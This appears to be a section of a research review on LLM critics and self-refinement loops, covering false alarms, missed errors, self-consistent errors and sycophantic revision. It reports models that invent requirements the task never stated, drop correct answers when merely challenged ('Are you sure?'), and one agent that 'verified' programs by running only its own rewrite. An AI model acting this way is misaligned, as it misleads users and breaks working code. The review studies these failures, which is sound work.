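### Judging without running or looking things up

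A critic without outside checks has to trace a program in text or recalculate a number to judge whether it is correct. If the critic makes a mistake while doing so, correct work can look wrong.

In Nusrat's experiment, each model saw the data for a calculation, such as the settings for a radiation treatment, and a colleague's answer. Half the answers were correct and half contained a planted error. In one version the model saw the colleague's full working, and in the other it saw only the final result, so it had to redo the calculation and compare.

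| Model | False alarms, full working shown | False alarms, only the result shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% |
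| Mistral Large 3 | 67% | 85% |

Six of the seven weaker models raised more false alarms when the working was hidden. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 between them when shown only the results, and each time they suggested replacing a correct number with a wrong one.

Some of these models also make the same mistake repeatedly. In its own calculations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 problems of one kind, which made its answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. A critic that makes this mistake sees a correct result as too low.

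False alarms about code do less damage, because many different programs can correctly solve the same problem. Farrag ran the "fixes" that reviewers proposed for programs still classed as correct after all the checks. Of 121 fixes, 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run. The other 86 passed.

The critic may also lack information about things the draft refers to. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examines why eight models rejected correct functions. In 19% of the cases, the model had misunderstood what a statement in the code did. Less often, it reported problems with code it could not see, such as parts of the standard Java library.

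Giving the critic some of the missing evidence may not help much. Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and put the results in the prompt. Rejections of correct programs fell by only 1.5 points, and with corrected labels there was no clear effect. Even when a few examples pass, the critic can still object to cases they do not cover.

Farrag also tried a coding agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, that was allowed to run programs. It rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct (18%), though some of those may have had real defects. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program under review with its own corrected version and ran only that version. A working corrected version is no evidence that the original was broken.

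### Correct work that looks unfamiliar

Mahmud read models' rejections of correct hardware designs and found three recurring causes. The models misapplied the language's rules, added timing or coding style requirements that were not in the specification, and objected to legal constructs from a newer dialect. Longer designs with several interacting parts drew the most rejections.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong or incomplete, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that the task did not state; in 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "at most"; and in 11.7%, it misread the task's requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.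 Some of the labels were wrong, so some of these explanations must have been right, most likely the boundary complaints.

A critic can also be right that a design is buggy but report a defect that does not exist. One hardware design in Mahmud's set failed because of a faulty reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called it buggy, but they blamed a legal construct and did not mention the reset. A test that scores only the verdict counts this as a success, but a reviser that followed the criticism would change the sound part and leave the fault in place. Across all twelve models, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, calling 74% of the buggy designs buggy but explaining only 41% of them correctly.

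### How far the rates carry over

The best current models raise few false alarms in these tests. In Nusrat's test, the five strongest models had false alarm rates of 4% or less and caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, most of which were large. In Mahmud's test, false alarm rates on correct designs ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

A critic that rarely rejects correct work on one task may reject it more often on another. With Farrag's longer prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the programs labelled correct, ten times its rate on Mahmud's hardware designs. Faulty labels account for part of that gap, and the tasks and prompts also differed.

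Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false if nearly all the drafts are right. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked results without the working, it caught 99% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct results. At those rates, if 10 out of 1,000 calculations are wrong, it would flag about 10 wrong ones and 40 right ones, so one alarm in five would be real. For the seven weaker models, Nusrat puts the share of real alarms under the same conditions at 9% or less.

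All these critics judged work from another source. In self-refinement, a model critiques its own draft, and self-bias may make it more lenient, which would mean fewer false alarms and more missed problems.

### A hundred rounds of blind bug-fixing

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs indefinitely. They used 20 competitive programming problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. A typical program was about 40 lines long. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the hidden tests within the time limit.

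The loop ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the model saw only the current program, not earlier versions or criticism. The researchers tried two ways of editing. With whole-file edits, the model wrote out the entire corrected program. With small edits, it named the most important bug and gave one passage to replace, or wrote "None" if it found no bug. In the small-edit prompt, the researchers wrote that the program "may or may not contain bugs".

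The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small models that are well behind the current ones. The table gives the repair and damage rates per round. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0 the same program should always get the same response.

| Programs at the start | Temperature | Edits | Gemini repair | Gemini damage | Qwen repair | Qwen damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
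| Correct | 0 | Small | 6.2% | 29.3% | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Correct | 0 | Whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Correct | 0.7 | Small | 2.0% | 21.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Correct | 0.7 | Whole file | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Incorrect | 0 | Small | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Incorrect | 0 | Whole file | 10.1% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Incorrect | 0.7 | Small | 0.7% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
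| Incorrect | 0.7 | Whole file | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each rate covers every round of the runs in that row. Programs that were correct at the start also have a repair rate, because a later round can fix an error that an earlier round introduced.

The repair rate was higher than the damage rate in only one of the sixteen combinations: Gemini rewriting whole files at temperature 0, starting from incorrect programs. That gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. With small edits, the damage rate was always nearly five times the repair rate or more. Gemini's 29.3% damage rate is also a minimum for its false-alarm rate in those runs, because it could break a correct program only by reporting a bug and editing the code.

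The rates are much lower at temperature 0.7, especially for whole-file edits, probably because runs could last longer rather than because randomness makes the critic more careful. The researchers stopped a run at temperature 0 as soon as a version repeated, but a run at 0.7 could continue to round 100, and every round that left the program's status unchanged lowered the average.

The results look worse than an ordinary loop's would because the model was given the program but not the problem it was supposed to solve. The critic in Self-Refine sees the task, but here the model had to guess it from the code. That makes real bugs hard to fix, and it makes the model more likely to object about inputs that the problem rules out.

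#### Endless cycles

If a loop without memory returns to an earlier version at temperature 0, it will repeat the same steps forever. Many of Gemini's runs ended in such a cycle, and this happened far more often with small edits than with whole-file edits.

In one cycle of two steps, the program computed the length of a domain name from two positions, *k* and *l*. The first round changed the formula from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, and the second changed it back. In each round, the model's explanation was an argument against the formula that its edit then inserted.

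Some runs alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the user would get a working one depended on when the loop stopped. Others ended when the model reported a bug but replaced the passage with identical text, or tried to replace a passage that was not in the program.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has often learned only one correct way to write a given program. When it rewrites the whole file, it can switch to that version in one step. When it makes small edits, it has to work within someone else's design, and may treat correct parts as bugs because they do not fit the version it learned. This would explain why small edits did more damage, but it is a guess that the experiments did not test directly.

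#### A "buggy code" signal inside the model

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked at Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They asked Qwen whether each program had a bug and kept the programs for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average, which gave a direction in activation space that points from "no bug" towards "bug".

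This direction separated the two groups almost perfectly in the network's later layers. It resembled the letters Y and N that Qwen used to answer no more than a random direction would, so it did not simply encode those letters. Pushing the activations along it also changed how many problems Qwen counted in a program, a task not used to find the direction.

The researchers then reran the bug-fixing loop while pushing the activations towards "bug" or "no bug". Pushing towards "no bug" stopped all editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program got fixed. Pushing towards "bug" made Qwen report more bugs, but its edits often targeted code that did not exist, which ended the run. A stronger push towards "bug" made Qwen output that a working "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug", and an equally strong push towards "no bug" made it approve a program that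 mistakenly printed "Hello, Word!".

The researchers built the direction from Qwen's own verdicts, so it tracks whether Qwen reports a bug, not whether the program has one. Adjusting it produces fewer false alarms and more misses, or the reverse, much as a more lenient or stricter prompt might, but does not make the model better at telling good code from bad.

### Smaller critics and longer loops

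*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Self-Refine did not reliably increase the share of problems solved and often reduced it. Critics reported flaws in working code, and the reviser introduced bugs while trying to fix the supposed flaws. This happened even when one model filled both roles. With smaller, cheaper critics, it happened more often and the total cost went up.

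False objections increase the compute used because the critic also decides when to stop. If the draft stays correct and each objection is independent of the last, a critic that wrongly objects to 10% of correct drafts needs about 1.1 attempts on average to approve one, while a critic that objects to 60% needs 2.5. Each extra attempt also requires a revision by the larger model, which could introduce an error.

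### Easy tasks, hard tasks and regression to the mean

Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025), a post on the company's blog, describes an experiment in which a critic ruined good answers. The experiment used 50 visual reasoning tasks, two models and five rounds of criticism and revision. Snorkel AI sorted the tasks by how well each model scored on them before any criticism.

| Model | Score on first answer | Average at the start | Average after five rounds | Tasks that changed |
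| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% or more | 98.1% | 56.9% | 8 worse, 0 better |
| o4-mini | 75% or more | 94.2% | 78.4% | 5 worse, 0 better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 35% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0 worse, 3 better |
| o4-mini | Below 35% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0 worse, 1 better |

Snorkel AI concluded that criticism harms performance on easy tasks because the critic invents errors, and helps on hard tasks because the errors are real. In one case, the model changed a correct "yes" to "no" after reporting a two-pixel discrepancy that did not exist.

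The groups are very small. Three improved tasks can raise a group's average by 60 points only if the group has at most five tasks. By the same reasoning, Claude's "easy" group has at most 19. At least 26 of the 50 tasks are therefore in the middle, and Snorkel AI gives no separate results for those.

Sorting tasks by first score also exaggerates both movements. A first score is partly luck, so the top group contains some tasks on which the model was lucky, and the bottom group contains some on which it was unlucky. That luck does not carry over to a second attempt, so both groups move back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

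Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 50 tasks right and answers each one twice, with no critic involved. It gets about 30 right the first time. On the second attempt, accuracy on those 30 tasks falls from 100% to about 60%, while accuracy on the other 20 rises from 0% to about 60%. These changes look very much like Claude's, even though total accuracy stays at about 60%.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so luck may not explain all of Snorkel AI's result. The 10% fall in overall accuracy is the better estimate of the loop's effect, because it includes every task and so cannot be a result of sorting. To separate the effect of criticism from luck, an experimenter could sort the tasks using one set of answers and measure the change from a second set, or rerun the tasks without a critic for comparison.

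Snorkel AI recommends no criticism for easy tasks and three to five rounds for hard ones. The arithmetic of a single round also favours leaving drafts alone when nearly all are right. Snorkel AI would identify easy tasks partly by whether the model's confidence is above 90%, but the experiment sorted tasks by their true scores, which a user does not have, and did not test whether confidence would sort them the same way.

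## Critics that overlook real problems

When a critic approves a wrong draft, the loop usually stops and the user receives a wrong answer that appears to have been checked. Allowing more rounds does not help, because the approved draft never enters another one. In the earlier invented example, the critic flags 60% of wrong drafts and the reviser fixes half of those. Each round, 40% of the wrong drafts are approved and leave the loop, 30% are corrected, and 30% stay wrong and go through another round. If corrected drafts stay right, the loop eventually fixes about 43% of the wrong drafts and approves the other 57% while they are still wrong.

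A critic can also miss the real error while flagging other problems. It might flag unclear variable names and a missing unit in a draft that is based on a misreading of the question. The reviser fixes both, and the next round starts from a draft that is clearer but still wrong.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct an error through criticism, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error, and fix it. A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. In Li's experiment with school word problems, GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its own wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27% of them, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired more of its wrong solutions than it recognised as wrong. Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

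A model can also locate a real error yet report one in a text that has none. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. When the models failed, they usually said that both notes contained an error. On one of the data sets, the models had identified the faulty sentence in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. A reviser would then get useful criticism of the faulty note, but would also be told about an error that the other note didn't contain.

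Locating errors is especially hard in long pieces of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. People marked the first mistake in each run, and six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Judging whether a run had failed was easier, though every judge tended either to flag good runs or to miss failures.

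The agents never noticed their own mistakes in 38.5% of runs. Those working on software often recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed errors that their reasoning had missed. Rahman and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the human annotations, and it located first mistakes better than all six judges, so training can provide this skill where size alone does not.

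### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by planting identical errors in two places. A chat model reads a conversation as one text with markers showing who wrote each part, so an experimenter can insert words into the model's own turn. In the internal condition, the error was in the model's unfinished answer, which the model then continued. In the external condition, the error was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. A model that corrects only the external error evidently has the knowledge.

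Tsui measured the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share answered correctly, internal error) ÷ (share answered correctly, external error)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer on 1.9% of one test set when the error was in its own output and on 65.2% when the error came from outside. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two conditions, was 97% (1 − 0.019/0.652).

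The three test sets contained 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems with mistakes language models had made themselves. Tsui ran them on 14 openly available models, none of them reasoning models (which are trained to write out long working before they answer). The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced it by 89.3%.

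| Average share answered correctly | Internal error | External error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the internal errors, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

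Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. After training on general text, chat models are trained on example conversations, and the people who write or choose these examples prefer polished, error-free answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of example conversations, the median answer contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on data like the first five collections therefore gets few examples of answers that start wrong and are then corrected.

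To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its average blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of the change was real improvement. On the GSM8K solutions, the model's score for correcting internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its score for correcting external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrank the blind spot. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models had small blind spots or none.

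The 64.5% is not an estimate of how often a critic in a refinement loop misses errors, because the models in the internal condition were not asked to check anything and simply carried on writing. In Self-Refine, the critic is explicitly told to look for problems and receives the draft in a new prompt, which is closer to the external condition. Tsui also planted errors that the models mostly had the knowledge to correct, and the models' own errors are harder to correct. When three small models were shown errors they had made and left uncorrected, this time in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and changing the apparent author did not help in the rest.

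In Li's experiment, the prompt presented the wrong solution as text to examine, without identifying the author, and Claude 3 Haiku still missed 90% of the errors.

### The label around the text

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, examined more closely how much the label marking a text's source matters. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and, for each experiment, kept 30 tasks in which the model failed to object to it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's stored memory.

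The researchers measured how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong. Across 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim under an outside label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of the 12. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when the same error appeared as a memory.

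Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so part of the effect could come from showing the model where to look. Two controls on Qwen2.5 72B suggest that this is not the main cause. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Putting plain brackets or a neutral tag around the repeated claim raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. Both a visible boundary and the label therefore seem to matter. General warnings had little effect. When the prompt said that earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen flagged the claim in 3.3% of tasks.

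Final answers barely improved, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. In Tsui's results, by contrast, moving the error made right answers much more common. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues asked for an audit in every version, including the baseline, while Tsui's models had no such instruction.

The explicit flag is still useful in a loop with a separate critic and reviser, because a critic that recalculates a number without saying so and then writes "looks good" gives the reviser nothing to act on. But a designer has to find a wrong claim before relabeling it, so the method does not solve the problem of finding errors.

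### Does knowing the location help?

The best-known evidence that language models overlook real mistakes comes from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of the solutions. Asking about each step separately found more mistakes but also produced more false alarms, probably because each extra question is another chance to report a mistake.

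Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true locations of the errors. The program deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they repeated this with locations chosen at random.

| Puzzle | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
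| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Using the true locations of mistakes gave a higher repair rate on every puzzle. Some right answers still became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and reach the right answer anyway. How often this happened is only roughly known, since most puzzles had only 45 solutions with right answers.

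Li's paper, posted in January 2026, seems to contradict this. Its abstract reports that hints about the location of an error hurt all three models, but the detailed results support that for only two of them.

| Model | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |

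DeepSeek did better with hints, though a difference of three problems could easily be chance.

Differences in design could explain the conflict. Tyen and colleagues supplied the true locations of errors, while Li's hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess directs the model to a correct step. Tyen and colleagues also removed the faulty step and everything built on it, whereas Li left the complete wrong solution in the model's context. Tyen and colleagues compared their results with leaving the answer unchanged, which repairs nothing, and by that standard even Li's weakest result, 13%, is a gain. Li instead compared hints with an unguided attempt to check and correct the whole solution. The two papers are therefore compatible, because a true location helps while a poor guess can be worse than no hint.

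Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested a case between these two, in which the model guesses where the first mistake is and the program deletes the text from that point on. They used eight models on six sets of problems and sent only wrong solutions for correction. The remaining text was free of mistakes only if the guess was at or before the first one. New attempts that started from clean text succeeded 2.7 times as often as those that started from text still containing the mistake. Some of that difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to fix, but it fits the explanation that bad guesses caused the losses in Li's experiment.

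The format of the solution also affected the guesses. When models had written their solutions as separate steps and chose a step by number, 36% to 90% of their guesses left clean text, depending on the model. When they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text, 17% to 67% did. Samanta and colleagues had no human annotations, so they used the consensus of three Claude models as the true location of the error.

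### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

DeepSeek's 30 errors were too few to confirm Li's hypothesis that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Li also offers a breakdown of the errors by type:

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 62% | 37% | 22% |
| Logic | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Understanding the problem | 25% | 38% | 44% |

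The order of the columns fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. Each model classified its own errors, which requires locating them, and the same experiment calls that ability into question. DeepSeek's percentages cannot describe all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44% or 22%. They would fit a total of 9, 18 or 27 errors. The figures for the other two models also run against the hypothesis. If calculation slips are easier to repair, GPT-3.5 should have repaired a clearly larger share of its errors than Claude, but it repaired a slightly smaller share.

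A related claim, that stronger models make errors that are harder to notice, has better support. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes answer GSM8K problems and asked GPT-4o mini to accept or reject each solution without seeing the answer key. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 55% of those from the model with 14 billion. The rise levelled off among the largest models, but the gap between small and large models is well outside the margin of error. The larger models' mistakes may be more convincing, or they may occur on harder problems that GPT-4o mini cannot solve either. In both cases, a critic's miss rate measured on one model's drafts may greatly underestimate its miss rate on a better model's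 drafts.

Stronger critics miss fewer errors. When critics reviewed a single Qwen model's drafts on harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of the errors and GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all drafts, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

### Errors that every sample repeats

A critic misses some errors only by chance and can catch them if it is run again. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop for writing olympiad proofs in which the critic seldom missed a critical error, and a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Rerunning the critic works only if it has a reasonable chance of detecting the error each time.

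Other errors recur every time a model answers the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives its most likely answer, then answers the same question 15 more times with some randomness, and all 16 answers are wrong in the same way. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on questions about science and general knowledge. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

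A common way to catch errors is to sample several answers and distrust those that disagree. Tan and colleagues scored such methods by how often they rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A method based on agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that vary across samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which appear in every sample. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors produce no disagreement.

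Another method was to ask the model whether its own answer was true, which is close to what a critic does in a refinement loop. It scored 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that vary but only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Methods that read the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors. A model's confidence in a self-consistent wrong answer seems to carry over into its judgement of that answer.

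Self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A critic from another model family is therefore more likely to notice these errors, although two models can share some of them.

### Why accuracy stalls

Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 drafts, 700 right and 300 wrong. The critic can detect the errors in 200 of the wrong drafts, and in each round it flags each of these with a probability of 80%. It never detects the errors in the other 100. The reviser fixes half of the flagged drafts, so each round repairs 40% of the remaining detectable errors and none of the undetectable ones. To keep the example simple, the critic raises no false alarms, and the loop checks every draft in each of a fixed number of rounds.

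| Rounds completed | Visible errors left | Invisible errors left | Accuracy | Share of all drafts flagged at the next check | Share of wrong drafts flagged at the next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 70.0% | 16.0% | 53% |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 78.0% | 9.6% | 44% |
| 2 | 72 | 100 | 82.8% | 5.8% | 33% |
| 3 | 43 | 100 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 16 | 100 | 88.4% | 1.2% | 11% |
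| 10 | 1 | 100 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

In general, if *v* is the share of drafts with visible errors at the start, *b* the share with invisible errors and *r* the repair rate for visible errors, then:

accuracy after *t* rounds = 1 − *b* − *v*(1 − *r*)ᵗ

The last term shrinks towards zero, and accuracy approaches 1 − *b*, here 90%. A better reviser would approach this limit faster but could not exceed it. A forecast that assumes every round repairs 27% of the remaining errors, as the first round did, would put accuracy at 98.7% after ten rounds.

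If the loop ends when the critic approves a draft, the result is worse, because the critic also overlooks a visible error 20% of the time. Each round fixes 40% of the remaining visible errors and approves 20%, so a third of all visible errors are never corrected. Together with the 100 invisible errors, this leaves about 167 wrong drafts and a final accuracy of 83.3%.

The last two columns of the table show why the stall is hard to notice from inside the loop. After ten rounds, the critic objects to only one draft in a thousand, which looks like success, but one draft in ten is wrong. The objections have become rare because the remaining errors are ones the critic cannot detect, not because its ability has changed.

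Rajput and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on real models. In their system, a cheap model answered each question, a second model approved or rejected the answer, and a stronger model replaced the rejected ones. They trained the cheap model on the replacements and repeated the process. In every round, the second model judged about 3% of the delivered answers wrong, but 14% to 32% were wrong according to the answer key. This result comes from a single training run, and the training made the cheap model worse, so it does not show accuracy levelling off.

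In a simulation where training did help, the error rate fell from 33% to 25% and stopped there, while a perfect checker brought it to zero. Simply dividing errors into those the checker can see and those it cannot predicts a rate of 33%. The simulated rate fell below that because learning from visible errors also corrected some invisible ones. A reviser that rewrites a whole draft might also remove an unseen error by accident, so real errors do not divide quite so cleanly into two groups.

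When approval ends the loop, the critic's measured miss rate can also improve without the critic getting better at finding errors. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments without an answer key, the models flagged a growing share of the wrong drafts over successive rounds and recognised a shrinking share of the right ones. Both trends could arise simply because approved drafts leave the loop. The first check removes the drafts that the critic accepts, including wrong ones in which it finds no error. Later rounds therefore contain mostly drafts that it has already rejected, and it tends to reject them again whether they are right or wrong.

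## How models revise when the criticism is wrong

A false objection does damage only if the reviser acts on it. In the earlier median example, the reviser followed one and broke a working program. It could instead have returned the program unchanged, perhaps with a note that Python counts from zero, or made a harmless edit, such as adding a comment explaining the list positions.

A typical reviser prompt supplies the criticism and asks for an improved version. Developers train chat models heavily to follow instructions, and returning the draft unchanged looks like a failure to do so. Models also tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this *sycophancy* and trace it partly to training on human ratings.

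### Revising programs that already work

Asking a model to revise its work can introduce errors even without criticism. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python exercises from MBPP, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. Reitich then asked the same model to revise those 357, so each revision could only preserve a working program or break it.

When the prompt contained only the task and the program, the model broke 28 programs (7.8%). When the prompt also included a helper text written by another model, Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%). Seventeen programs broke both times, 83 only with the helper text, and 11 only without it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 15 to 25 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Reitich left out the 603 programs that had failed at first, some of which the helper text might have repaired.

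### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested what happens when someone questions an answer without giving a reason. Ten models of that time chose answers from fixed options on seven tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. A simulated user then challenged each answer, whether it was right or wrong. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Results for six of the models were:

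| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 40.9% | 52.1% | −21.6 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | −35.1 |

The first column of percentages is the damage rate. The second is the share of wrong answers that the model changed, which is higher than the repair rate because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their reactions depended somewhat on whether the answer was correct. They still lost accuracy because they started with more right answers than wrong ones and did not always replace a wrong answer with the right one.

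How often the models abandoned right answers depended heavily on how the user challenged them. "Are you sure?" made them change 24.8% of their right answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" made them change 54.4%. Laban and colleagues also tried a user who claimed a PhD in linguistics (43.9%) and one who said a teacher had called the answer wrong (52.2%). They concluded that posing as an authority is effective, but plain disagreement had a slightly larger effect than either claim. In a refinement loop, any critique that reports a problem also expresses disagreement.

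### Wavering answers and prompt bias

*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of such changes. The figures below come from this first version. A later version (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, adds DeepSeek.

The simplest test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Changing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so the last column can be calculated from the others.

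| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | about 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | about 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | about 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | about 68% |

Llama changed most of its answers whether they were right or wrong, and ended up about as accurate as a coin toss. When the researchers repeated the prompt for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

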